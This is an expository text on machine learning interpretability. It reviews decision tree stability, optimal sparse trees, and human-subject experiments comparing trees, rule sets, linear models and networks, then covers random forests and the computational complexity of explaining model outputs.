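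Near ties like this are common in real data. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) looked for trees almost as good as the best possible one. They scored each tree by its share of errors plus 0.02 per leaf, and allowed at most five questions on a path. On home-equity credit data, they found 528 trees within 0.01 of the best score. Some may differ in only one minor question, but finding so many is a reason not to treat the feature at the top of a tree as the most important cause of the outcome.

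Instability doesn't make a finished tree harder to predict, so Räz leaves it out of his account of interpretability. But it matters to people who use a model over time. A loan officer who has learned one tree may have to learn a new one after the bank retrains the model with another month of data, even if most applicants get the same answer as before.

### Smaller trees and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to limit the tree's depth. The table compares trees that Izza and colleagues trained with two tools, Interpretable AI and ITI. They limited the Interpretable AI trees to depth 6, while ITI pruned its trees but had no depth limit.

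| Dataset | Leaves, depth limit | Accuracy, depth limit | Leaves, no limit | Accuracy, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 64 | 58% | 2,429 | 68% |
| spambase | 32 | 75% | 72 | 91% |
| bank | 57 | 88% | 734 | 86% |
| adult | 42 | 78% | 255 | 73% |

The smaller trees were much less accurate on the first two datasets and more accurate on the other two, where the larger trees may have fitted noise. The programs also select their questions differently, so the table does not isolate the effect of the depth limit.

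Pruning starts with a large tree and replaces some of its branches with leaves when the loss of accuracy is small enough. Growing the tree first can preserve useful questions that stopping early would miss, because a question that seems useless alone may be valuable combined with the next one, as when two switches control the same light. But pruning leaves the remaining questions unchanged, so it can't fix a poor question near the top. It also removes distinctions that may matter for a few unusual cases.

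A more ambitious method searches for the tree that minimises

share of training examples misclassified + *λ* × number of leaves.

When *λ* is 0.02, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 2% of the examples. These searches use the number of leaves as a proxy for interpretability.

Finding the best tree of a limited size is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) introduced the first practical algorithm for finding provably optimal trees for data with only yes-or-no features. *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to trees that predict numbers, and its algorithm often found the best tree within seconds.

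van der Linden and colleagues compared optimal and greedy trees on 109 real datasets and found that the optimal ones were smaller and more accurate on average. Earlier studies had disagreed, mainly because some limited the depth of the greedy trees and others did not. As the amount of training data increased, greedy trees with no depth limit came to match or exceed the accuracy of optimal trees, but they remained larger. The main advantage of an optimal tree is therefore that it needs fewer leaves for similar accuracy.

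The main drawback is computing time, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls an "interpretability tax". On bicycle-rental data, an exact search took Babbar and colleagues about 1,000 seconds, while their own method took about ten with almost no loss of accuracy. Their method searches thoroughly for the questions near the top of the tree and first fills in the lower ones greedily, since good trees tend to have greedy choices near their leaves. It can then improve the lower branches separately. Exact methods generally handle only tens of features and shallow trees. Many also need numerical features converted into yes-or-no questions in advance, which can exclude the best threshold.

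Optimal trees can still have redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues checked published examples from two programs for optimal sparse trees and found that between 55% and 75% of the paths had at least one.

A better search also cannot avoid the limits of the tree form. The hallway light is again an example, with every combination of switches equally common and *λ* set to 0.02. For four switches, the correct tree has 16 leaves and a score of 0.32, which beats the 0.52 for a single leaf that always gives the same answer. For five switches, the correct tree has 32 leaves and a score of 0.64, so the provably best tree is the single leaf, which is completely predictable but wrong half the time.

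## Trees, rules, formulas and small networks tested on people

Following a decision tree takes no arithmetic, while a linear model requires a sum and a neural network requires many sums, each feeding into the next. People should therefore be best at predicting the output of trees and worst at predicting that of networks. Slack and colleagues tested this by asking 1,000 people to run all three kinds of model by hand.

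Slack and colleagues trained the models on four invented datasets: two with two features, one with three and one with five. The data were simple enough for every model to classify all the test cases correctly, so accuracy differences could not affect the comparison. Each participant saw a tree, a logistic regression and a network in random order, each trained on a different dataset. For each model, participants first worked out whether the output for a given input was "yes" or "no". The researchers then changed one feature slightly and asked for the new output, a counterfactual simulation task.

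### Counting the operations in one prediction

Slack and colleagues compared these different models on one scale by counting the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one input. In their example tree, which has two features, *a* and *b*, the input *a* = −80, *b* = 200 reaches a leaf after five questions, and *a* = −64, *b* = 115 reaches one after ten.

At each question the computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes a comparison. At the leaf it does one more look-up and one more check. A path with *d* questions therefore takes 3*d* + 2 operations.

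| Input | Questions | Look-ups | Checks and comparisons | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = −80, *b* = 200 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| *a* = −64, *b* = 115 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 32 |

A person reading a tree diagram needs fewer operations than this count includes, because they can see whether a path has ended. But every question adds the same three operations to the count, so counting operations ranks paths through a tree in the same order as counting questions.

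The count varies from one input to another only for trees. A logistic regression or a network goes through the same steps every time, and the network has many more of them. For two features, the regression needs two multiplications before its final formula. The network worksheet that Slack and colleagues reproduce needs 18: six in the first layer, nine in the second and three for the output. (They describe the network as having one hidden layer of three units, but this worksheet shows two.)

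### How many people got the right answer

Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 participants who passed a simple addition test and said they had fully tried. The correct answer was "yes" half the time, so guessing would have produced about 465 correct answers in each task.

| Model | Simulation | Changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
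| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did significantly better with the tree than with the regression or the network on both tasks. They also did significantly better with the regression than with the network on changed inputs (*p* = 0.003), but the regression's lead in simulation was not significant. Slack and colleagues multiplied every *p*-value by 28 to correct for the number of tests they considered. Without this correction, the *p*-value for that lead would be about 0.046, so the evidence is inconclusive about whether the regression is easier to run than the network.

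All the scores were significantly better than chance except the network's 54% on changed inputs (*p* = 0.78 after the correction). Slack and colleagues call a model locally interpretable only if people can do both tasks, so the tree and the regression qualified but the network did not.

A person who guesses is right half the time, so these percentages overstate how many participants could run each model. Suppose some participants could run a model reliably and everyone else guessed. A score of 77% then means about 54% could run the tree, since half of the remaining 46% would have guessed correctly. By the same calculation, 27% could run the regression and 20% the network. The regression had at most five features and came with step-by-step instructions, so 27% is a poor result for a model that researchers routinely call interpretable.

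### What the worksheets did for the network

The worksheets probably explain why the network came so close to the regression in simulation. Participants multiplied, added and filled in a box, and for the network they did this again on the next page. They could reach the right answer without understanding how the network behaved. The test therefore measured how accurately people follow instructions. That is enough to simulate a model in Lipton's practical sense, but it is little evidence of whether they could have predicted the output without the worksheet.

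For the changed input, participants saw the numbers they had already worked out but had no boxes for a new calculation. They could update the regression's total by multiplying the change by one weight, but in the network the change could affect every unit in the first layer and, through them, every unit in the next.

In an example that Slack and colleagues reproduce, *a* changes from −85 to −89, which raises the output of one first-layer unit from 206.54 to 216.22. All three units in the next layer have negative totals, so they pass on zero. One of these totals falls from −221 to about −232, but the unit still passes on zero. The final total therefore stays at −4.78 and the answer is still "no". A participant had to trace the change through two layers to find out that it made no difference.

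Participants spent much less time on the changed inputs than on the original ones. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were reasoning from their earlier work instead of starting again. This seems right for the tree and the regression, where people scored about as well as before. With the network, many people may simply have guessed.

The researchers also showed the tree as a diagram and the other two models as pages of arithmetic. The experiment therefore tested each model in only one display. A network with a better display might have scored higher, and a tree written out as a list of comparisons might have scored lower.

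### Whether more operations mean more mistakes

People took longer as the operation count rose, most clearly in simulation. Some participants spent more than 30 minutes on a network. In pilot studies, people took so long that the researchers dropped a planned dataset with ten features.

Accuracy followed the number of operations less closely. People made more mistakes on longer paths through trees, but accuracy showed no clear trend for the regressions or networks. The regressions covered only a narrow range of counts, and some participants may not have understood the task at all, which would hide any effect of the count. The networks also had much higher counts than the regressions, so when people failed on the largest networks, with more than 100 operations, Slack and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the number of operations or something else about networks.

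The number of operations is therefore a reasonable proxy for people's effort, and in trees for their mistakes, but it can't yet be used to compare a tree of 30 operations with a regression of 30.

### Some operations are harder than others

An operation count gives a comparison the same weight as a multiplication, but people find some operations harder than others. Virgolin and colleagues measured the difference by asking people questions about formulas. In one question, people had to find the value of (5*x*<sub>1</sub> + 1)/cos(*x*<sub>2</sub> − 3.14) when *x*<sub>1</sub> is 8 and *x*<sub>2</sub> is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost −1, so the answer is −41. Other questions were about how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it ever becomes negative.

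They collected 2,672 answers from 334 people, mostly by writing to university departments and posting on social media. They then multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence in them, and fitted a linear model to predict this score from the form of the formula:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings.

A formula's size is the total number of variables, constants and operations in it. Non-arithmetic operations include sines, powers and square roots, and a nesting is one of these applied directly to another.

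Adding another variable to a sum increases the size by two and the number of operations by one, so it lowers the score by 0.9. Taking the sine of a square root lowers the score by 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.4 + 4.5 = 8.6 points, more than nine times as much. As a result, sin(√*x*), which has three symbols, scores about 66, lower than a sum of six variables, which has eleven symbols and scores about 74.

These weights are rough. The fitted model's score differs from the actual score by 26% on average, and size and the number of operations rise together, so their separate weights mean little. The data also combine two tasks, predicting an output and describing a formula's general behaviour. The large penalty for nesting is still plausible, because a person has to work out the inner function before starting the outer one, and know what both do.

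### Rule sets for feeding and treating aliens

A rule set has no arithmetic, but it can still be complicated if it has many rules or long ones, defines new concepts, or mentions the same feature repeatedly. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied each of these to see which slows people down most. The answer matters for training because a program that penalises the wrong kind of complexity may lose accuracy without making its rules any easier to use.

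Lage and colleagues wrote rules about aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. One version of the rules described what an alien likes to eat, and the other described which drugs would treat it. One rule might be that when it is raining and the alien is grumpy or calm, it wants dairy or vegetables. An on-screen dictionary listed the foods in each group. Each question was about a different alien, so participants could not carry over what they had learned.

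Participants did three tasks with these rules. In simulation, they used the rules and some facts about the alien to choose what to recommend. In verification, they saw a recommendation and said whether it agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they said whether changing one fact, such as "hoarse" to "anxious", would change the verdict on a recommendation.

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, one for each type of complexity in each setting. Their longer account, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), gives the full figures. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

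| Change to the rule set | Range tested | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 lines | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in the output of a rule | 2 to 5 terms | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 concepts | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | – | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant terms | 2 to 5 repetitions | +1.9 | +0.9 |

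New concepts had the largest effect. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds. New concepts had a significant effect in both settings, but repetition did not have one in either. Based on the printed *p*-values, the two effects of length pass the researchers' strict test only in the medical setting, although the researchers write that this happened in the food setting.

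Lage and colleagues point out that earlier methods for training rule sets tried to reduce overlap between rules, the kind of repetition that mattered least in their experiments. They suggest paying more attention to length and to how a model introduces new concepts.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, so people seem to have dealt with harder rules by taking longer. In pilot studies, people under time pressure preferred guessing to leaving a question unanswered, and their accuracy fell sharply. A doctor with one minute to use a rule set might therefore make mistakes on rules that only slowed participants down.

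People made more mistakes on counterfactual questions than in simulation, and in the experiments on length their odds of a correct answer were about a fifth or a quarter as high. They also took 9 to 21 seconds longer. Participants in the study by Slack and colleagues answered questions about changed inputs quickly, but they had just worked out the original output, while the participants with the alien rules had to check a recommendation both before and after the change.

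The main weakness is that Lage and colleagues wrote only one rule set for each combination of conditions. If the set with five concepts was harder to use for some other reason, this would look like an effect of the concepts. The similar results in the two settings do not rule this out, because both used rules with the same logical structure. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports earlier experiments by the same group, which used only verification and found the same broad pattern, including the advantage of one long line over several short ones.

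### Working memory and named concepts

The advantage of writing concepts out surprised Lage and colleagues because it seems to contradict a well-known idea in psychology. In 1956 George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but that one item can be a chunk of several smaller ones. Someone who recognises the names of three American agencies in the letters CIAFBINSA has to remember only three items instead of nine.

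By this reasoning, a rule set should become easier to follow if it names a combination of conditions and then uses the name. If "windy" means "coughing or checking the news", for example, a later rule can be shortened to "if windy". But a participant who has just met this definition does not know it the way people know "FBI". They have to find the definition, check whether it applies, and then return to the rule. When the conditions are written out in the rule, they can check them there.

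Each named concept appeared only twice in the rule set, so participants had little chance to learn it. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether names help when concepts are more familiar or occur more often. A doctor who sees "hypertension" in a scoring system does not need to look it up, and would probably read the word faster than a list of blood pressure readings. Their result is therefore evidence only against names that readers don't already know.

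The limit of about seven items also matters more for one of Lipton's two senses of simulatability than for the other. It is a serious obstacle to holding a whole model in mind at once, since even a modest tree has more than seven questions. It is less of an obstacle to working through a model on paper, which requires remembering only intermediate results. A person needs only to keep their place in a tree, but needs a running total in a linear model and the outputs of three units in the small network before starting the next layer. This order matches that of the scores in the experiment with trees, regressions and networks, although that study did not measure memory.

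Memory matters more when people have to apply a model without seeing it. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues used decision trees to teach people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that needed further tests (*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*). More rules contain more knowledge but can overload the learner, so the researchers had to choose which rules to teach. They found that a tree's characteristics correlated with how well people understood it.

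### Which part of a tree makes it hard

The previous section argued that two measures of a tree's size, the number of questions on a path and the number of leaves in the whole tree, matter for different tasks. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested this on people in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*. They used trees with between 3 and 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish by features such as feathers, fins and number of legs. Sixty-nine people took part, and 52 answered all 98 of the study's questions.

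Participants classified animals using the trees. They also said which features would have to change for an animal to move to another class, which is close to the original form of counterfactual simulation. In other tasks, they checked whether a tree agreed with a general statement and looked for unusual properties, such as a bird that does not fly.

The most important influence was question depth, Piltaver and colleagues' term for the depth of the deepest leaf that a person must reach to answer. When people classified animals, greater question depth significantly increased their time in 13 of 18 comparisons and their ratings of difficulty in 16 of 18. The total number of leaves mattered less in this task, because people could ignore most of them. The difference was smaller when people had to check statements or find unusual properties, since both require looking at more of the tree.

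Participants also rated how hard 11 whole trees were to understand. The average rating correlated strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) and less with the depth of the tree (0.57). Piltaver and colleagues proposed a more elaborate measure that counts the branches on the way to each leaf and gives more weight to leaves that many animals reach. Its correlation was 0.94, so on these trees it did no better than counting leaves.

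The number of leaves alone is therefore a good proxy for people's opinion of a small tree, but not for how long they take to predict a particular case. A tree with many leaves may still be quick to use if common cases are near the top, as Piltaver and colleagues recommend.

People also strongly preferred a tree drawn as a diagram to one written as indented text, with an average rating of 2.3 on a scale from −3 to 3. They preferred meaningful names for features and classes to meaningless ones by 1.5. These preferences were about as strong as their preference for a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10, which averaged 1.9. Changing the labels doesn't change the model's outputs or size, so measuring interpretability by size alone leaves out the effect of labels.

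Because the subject is familiar, some correct answers may come from knowledge of biology. Someone who reads that an animal gives milk can say "mammal" without looking at the tree. The other two studies prevented this by using invented data and aliens, but that choice also removed the meaningful names that help people in practice.

### Tables, trees and rules compared

The same model can often take several forms. The small loan tree in the previous section, for example, also fits in a table:

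| Missed a payment in the past year? | Borrowing more than a year's salary? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Will not repay |
| No | Yes | Will not repay |
| No | No | Will repay |

This is a single-hit table, meaning every applicant fits exactly one row. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared such tables with trees and rules. According to Piltaver and colleagues, participants classified cases, checked statements against a model, and decided whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded accuracy, time and confidence, and the results favoured single-hit tables. Lage and colleagues add that the study was about credit scoring and that people preferred the tables and answered more accurately with them.

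A table may help because the questions always come in the same order and a reader can scan down one column. But a table with *k* yes-or-no questions may need 2<sup>k</sup> rows, so the advantage is likely to shrink or disappear as the number of features grows. All the participants were business students with no experience of any of the three forms, and people who work with trees every day might have done best with trees.

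Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked only for opinions. They showed 50 students pairs of models from three programs that build trees and three that build rules, and asked which model in each pair was more understandable. The students found trees more understandable than rules. A person may find one form more understandable but make fewer mistakes with another, so this result does not contradict the credit scoring study.

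Later researchers have cited Allahyari and Lavesson for opposite conclusions about model size. Piltaver and colleagues report that more complex models seemed less understandable, whereas Lage and colleagues list the study among those in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable. Both descriptions are possible because Allahyari and Lavesson established the negative relation with any confidence for only one of their two datasets.

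A larger model might seem clearer for good reasons. People may find a tree absurd if it approves loans after a single question about age, while a bigger tree with added questions about income and debts includes the reasons they expect. Lage and colleagues also mention a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which more complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people understand accurately how it worked. The longer explanations described more of the same system, and leaving things out would have left people guessing. Adding questions to a tree, by contrast, gives people more to predict.

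Under the predictive definition, the one-question tree is more interpretable even if everybody dislikes it, because anyone can predict what it will do. Ratings of understandability can still be useful. In the alien experiments and the study of animal trees, difficulty ratings largely followed how long people took. But Lage and colleagues warn that online workers may rate quick tasks as easy because finishing sooner raises their hourly pay.

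### Trained readers and lay readers

The predictive definition refers to an informed person, and the study of animal trees best compares people with different amounts of training. Those who answered every question included 19 experts with doctorates in data mining and 26 students who had taken at least an introductory course in it.

| Task | Experts correct | Students correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 99% | about 97% |
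| Say what must change to reach another class | 96% | 83% |
| Find an unusual property | 89% | 64% |

Students and experts did equally well on the remaining task, checking a statement. Students took about two seconds longer to classify an animal, and the best students matched some of the best experts. Training therefore made little difference to following a path in a small tree, but it helped a good deal with reasoning about what would change the output or what could be learned about a class from the tree. A study that tests only forward simulation may miss much of what expertise adds.

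The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the experts were also older researchers in a demanding field and may have been better at puzzles in general. The students were not laypeople either, and the general public would probably have done worse, particularly on the last two tasks.

Lage and colleagues saw directly how hard laypeople find such tasks. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each two chances to answer a set of three practice questions correctly. More than half failed, and the analysis covers only 367 people. The researchers suggest that so many failed because the tasks were designed with experts in mind. The results therefore describe people who could already handle simple logic rather than the average online worker.

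This selection also affects comparisons between studies. Slack and colleagues kept 93% of their participants, including many who may never have understood how to use the worksheets. If they had required three correct practice answers, their score of 64% for logistic regression would probably have been much higher. The published figures therefore don't show that rule sets are easier to predict than linear models.

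None of these experiments tested the effect of expertise in a model's subject, as distinct from expertise in models. None compared a lender's predictions about a credit model, or a doctor's predictions about a treatment model, with a novice's. The invented datasets and aliens let the researchers measure how people handle a model's logic, but not whether a specialist could use familiar concepts to handle a larger model.

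The models were also tiny compared with many in use. The largest had five features, ten rules or eleven leaves, whereas one of the trees in the previous section had 2,429 leaves. In the alien experiments, each extra rule added about 1.1 seconds. At that rate, applying a set of 5,000 rules to one case would take about an hour and a half, but nobody has shown that the rate holds for sets that large. People might search a long list faster, or they might lose their place and give up. Piltaver and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to larger trees.

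## Random forests: many readable trees, one unreadable model

People found the small trees in the animal experiment easy to follow. A random forest often contains hundreds of trees, most of them much larger. A person can still follow any one of these trees, but the model's output depends on all of them.

### How a forest grows and why it is accurate

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) describes the standard method. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 loans. For each tree, the program draws 1,000 records at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw, so some records appear more than once and about a third do not appear at all. It then grows a tree greedily on this sample, but considers only a few features, chosen at random, for each question. If there are 1,000 features, Breiman's rule allows ten. The trees grow to full size without pruning. To predict a new case, the program runs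 it through every tree and outputs the most common answer, or the average if the answers are numbers.

Combining trees helps only if they make different mistakes. If three trees are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

of the time. With 25 such trees, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Real trees grow from the same records, so their errors overlap and the gain is smaller. The random choice of records and features reduces the overlap.

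Breiman proved that the error rate of a large forest is at most *ρ*(1 − *s*²)/*s*². Here *s* is the trees' strength, the average margin by which votes for the right answer exceed votes for the most popular wrong one, and *ρ* is the average correlation between trees. He tested forests on invented data with ten classes and 1,000 yes-or-no features, each carrying only a little information. The trees in his best forest were wrong 60% of the time on average, but the forest was wrong only 2.8% of the time. With *s* = 0.28 and *ρ* = 0.065, the formula gives a limit of 76%. That limit is much too loose to predict the error, as Breiman expected, but the formula shows why designers want strong, weakly correlated trees.

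In a separate essay on two cultures of statistics, Breiman (2001) compared forests with single trees on ten datasets. These are five of them.

| Dataset | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |

Breiman also proves that a forest's error approaches a limit as the number of trees grows, so extra trees do not make it overfit. Designers who care only about accuracy therefore have little reason to keep a forest small.

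### Eight hours for one prediction

Suppose a forest has 500 trees, and an applicant's record passes through 12 questions in each. To predict the output, a person has to answer 500 × 12 = 6,000 questions. At five seconds each, this takes eight hours and 20 minutes, compared with one minute for a single tree.

The person can stop once more than half of the trees agree. But even if every tree gives the same answer, that takes 251 trees, or just over four hours. This time is the main obstacle. Occasional mistakes matter less than they would in a long sum, because a wrong turn affects only one of the 500 votes.

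A more practical method is to read a random sample of the trees and assume the rest vote in the same proportions. The table shows how often this correctly predicts the forest's answer to a yes-or-no question.

| Share of trees on the winning side | Reading 1 tree (1 minute) | Reading 25 trees (25 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 85% |
| 70% | 70% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% |

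Someone with half an hour can therefore predict a forest's output well when its trees mostly agree. The method works worst when the vote is close, which is also when a small change in the applicant's record is most likely to change the output.

### Why no single path explains the vote

Suppose 260 of the 500 trees vote to refuse an applicant and 240 vote to approve. One tree refuses because of a missed payment, another because the loan is large, and a third because savings are low. Each path explains only one tree's vote, and a person who reads a single path may have picked a tree that voted to approve.

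The same applies to counterfactual questions. In a single tree, changing a feature that is not on the applicant's path cannot change the output, but in a forest, nearly every feature may be on the applicant's path in at least one tree. If the applicant saves more, the outputs of 5 trees may change, or of 50, and the person has to recheck the trees to see whether the refusals fall below half.

In Breiman's synthetic data, a typical tree was right 40% of the time and the forest 97.2%. The two could agree only when both were right (at most 40% of the time) or both gave the same wrong answer (at most 2.8%), so they agreed at most 42.8% of the time. Someone who used a typical tree to predict the forest's answers would usually have been wrong, even if they read the tree perfectly.

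A forest can be merged into one tree, but the result is hard to read. With three trees of eight leaves each, someone could attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result. The merged tree would have up to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 leaves, compared with 24 in the three separate trees. If each original path has three questions, each merged path has up to nine, so the reader saves little or no work on a single prediction and has a far larger structure to survey.

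The true number of leaves may be smaller, because some combinations are impossible, as when one path requires an age under 30 and another an age over 50, and some neighbouring regions have the same output and can share a leaf. But the limit grows quickly, and for ten trees of eight leaves each it is more than a billion.

### Breiman's verdict

Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called tracing the vote of 100 trees "a Herculean task".

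Breiman's high mark for trees came partly from experience. In the late 1970s he studied why criminal trials in Colorado took so long, and showed a large decision tree to the state's judges. One question in the tree separated a district with longer delays from the rest. Breiman did not comment, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another, in effect, that he had known the people in that district were dragging their feet. The judge drew a conclusion about the courts from one question, without simulating the tree.

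Breiman thought statisticians should first find the most accurate model, even when that model is a forest, and then try to understand it, because "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information". He meant information about the process that produced the data, such as which symptoms are related to survival. A forest may provide that information even if nobody can predict its output. His argument depends on the forest being more accurate, which is not always the case. In the pneumonia study, the additive models did slightly better than a forest.

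### Counting every node

In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) replaced such grades with a number they call decision complexity, the minimum number of parameters a trained classifier needs to make a prediction on a new case. For a tree they count all the nodes, both questions and leaves, and for a forest they add up the nodes of all its trees. They count features for a linear model and connections for a neural network.

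They calculated it for models that predict whether an offender will reoffend, whether a person earns more than $50,000, and whether a borrower is a good credit risk.

| Model | Reoffending | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Full tree of depth 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| Single tree, usual method | 779 | 5,101 | 329 |
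| Random forest, 100 trees | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 |

The measure reflects the size of a whole model better than the work of one prediction, because a prediction uses only the nodes on one path through each tree. The reoffending forest has about 591 nodes per tree. If the trees were balanced, each path would have about eight questions, and a prediction would require answering about 800 across all the trees. That is close to the 700 connections in the network, which uses every connection for each prediction. Real trees are often unbalanced, so many paths are probably longer, but the forest's score of 59,126 still greatly exaggerates how much more work its predictions take than the network's.

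The number also conflicts with Jo and colleagues' judgement. The ordinary single tree scores higher than the network on two of the three datasets, yet they rate the tree's simulatability as medium and the network's as low. Like the operation counts in the previous section, a parameter count treats every part as equally hard. It is more useful for comparing a forest with a single tree, because their parts are of the same kind.

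### Ranking models by what a computer can work out

A more formal approach measures how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, count one class of models as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering it belongs to an easier class of computing problems. They consider models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, and ask these questions about a case:

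- What is the smallest number of features that must change to flip the output?
- What is the smallest set of features that fixes the output, whatever the values of the others?
- Does a particular set of features fix the output?
- If some features are fixed, how many combinations of the others give the output "yes"?

For a linear model, the first two questions are easy to answer. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 5 or more. The applicant below scores 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so the lender approves them.

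| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Effect on the total of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | −5 | no | −5 |
| Has a steady job | 4 | yes | −4 |
| Has savings | 3 | yes | −3 |
| Owns a home | 2 | yes | −2 |
| Has a guarantor | 1 | no | +1 |

The smallest change comes from the top of the list. One missed payment lowers the total to 4, and the lender refuses. We can find the smallest set of features that guarantees approval by fixing features from the top down and assuming the worst about the rest. With no missed payment, the total could still be as low as 0, and with a steady job as well, it could be as low as 4. Adding savings guarantees at least 7, so these three features are enough. A computer only has to sort the list and add, however many features there are.

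A computer can find the smallest change for a tree by working upwards from the leaves. At each question, it counts the changes needed on the applicant's branch, counts those needed on the other branch and adds one, then keeps the smaller number. The number it keeps at the top question is the fewest changes needed. A network has no known shortcut like this, because the effect of one change can depend on all the others.

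Barceló and colleagues state their results using several standard complexity classes. A problem is easy if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. coNP contains the problems for which a computer can check evidence for a "no" answer in polynomial time. Problems complete for Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> are probably harder still, because researchers expect them to remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions.

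| Question | Linear model | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Smallest set that fixes the output | easy | NP-complete | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| Does this set fix the output? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| How many combinations give "yes"? | #P-complete | easy | #P-complete |

Trees are more interpretable than networks on every question, and linear models are more interpretable than networks on every question except counting. This agrees with the common opinion that networks are the least interpretable of the three. Whether trees or linear models are more interpretable depends on what someone wants to know.

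Izza and colleagues found that removing redundant conditions from a path in a decision tree is quick. However, it is NP-complete to find the smallest set of conditions that still guarantees the output.

Counting is listed as hard for linear models because their weights can have many digits. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can count in reasonable time when the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in doctors' scoring systems. Even with long weights, a computer can quickly approximate the count closely.

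They also compare networks of different depths, because all the network entries above hold for networks with only a few layers. For networks whose weights have few digits, they show that finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with six. This result uses a finer classification of hard problems and needs an extra assumption.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, ask similar questions about whole models, such as which is the smallest set of features that fixes the output for every possible case. For trees and networks, finding this set is easier than finding the smallest set for one case, but for linear models it is harder. Suppose a linear model has weights 10, 10 and 1 and outputs "yes" at a total of 10 or more. The third feature never affects the output, because adding 1 to a total of 0, 10 or 20 never carries it across the threshold. A reader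 can't tell this from the weight alone, and with hundreds of weights with many digits, a computer may have to search a huge number of totals to find out. Linear models that are easy to explain case by case may therefore be hard to explain as a whole.

### Why a vote makes questions harder

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) ask the same four questions about ensembles, models such as random forests that combine the votes of several others. All four questions become intractable for forests of unlimited size, meaning no polynomial-time method can answer them unless widely held assumptions about computing are false.

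The questions stay intractable even if every tree has a small constant size. A logic puzzle called 3-SAT shows how this can happen. The puzzle is to assign true or false to many variables so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition has three parts, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and is met if at least one part holds. A tree with three questions and four leaves can check each condition.

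A small decision tree can check each condition in a 3-SAT puzzle. For a puzzle with 100 conditions, a forest of those 100 trees plus 99 trees that always answer "no" outputs "yes" only if all 100 conditions are met, by 100 votes to 99. A person can read each tree in seconds, but finding a change to the input that turns a "no" into a "yes" means solving the puzzle, and 3-SAT is NP-complete.

Reducing the number of trees works better. If the number is fixed, a computer can go through all the combinations of leaves. As in the merged tree, the leaf counts multiply, so *k* trees with *m* leaves each have at most *m*<sup>k</sup> combinations. A computer can easily check 512 combinations, but 20 trees of eight leaves have up to about 10<sup>18</sup>, so the number of trees has to be very small.

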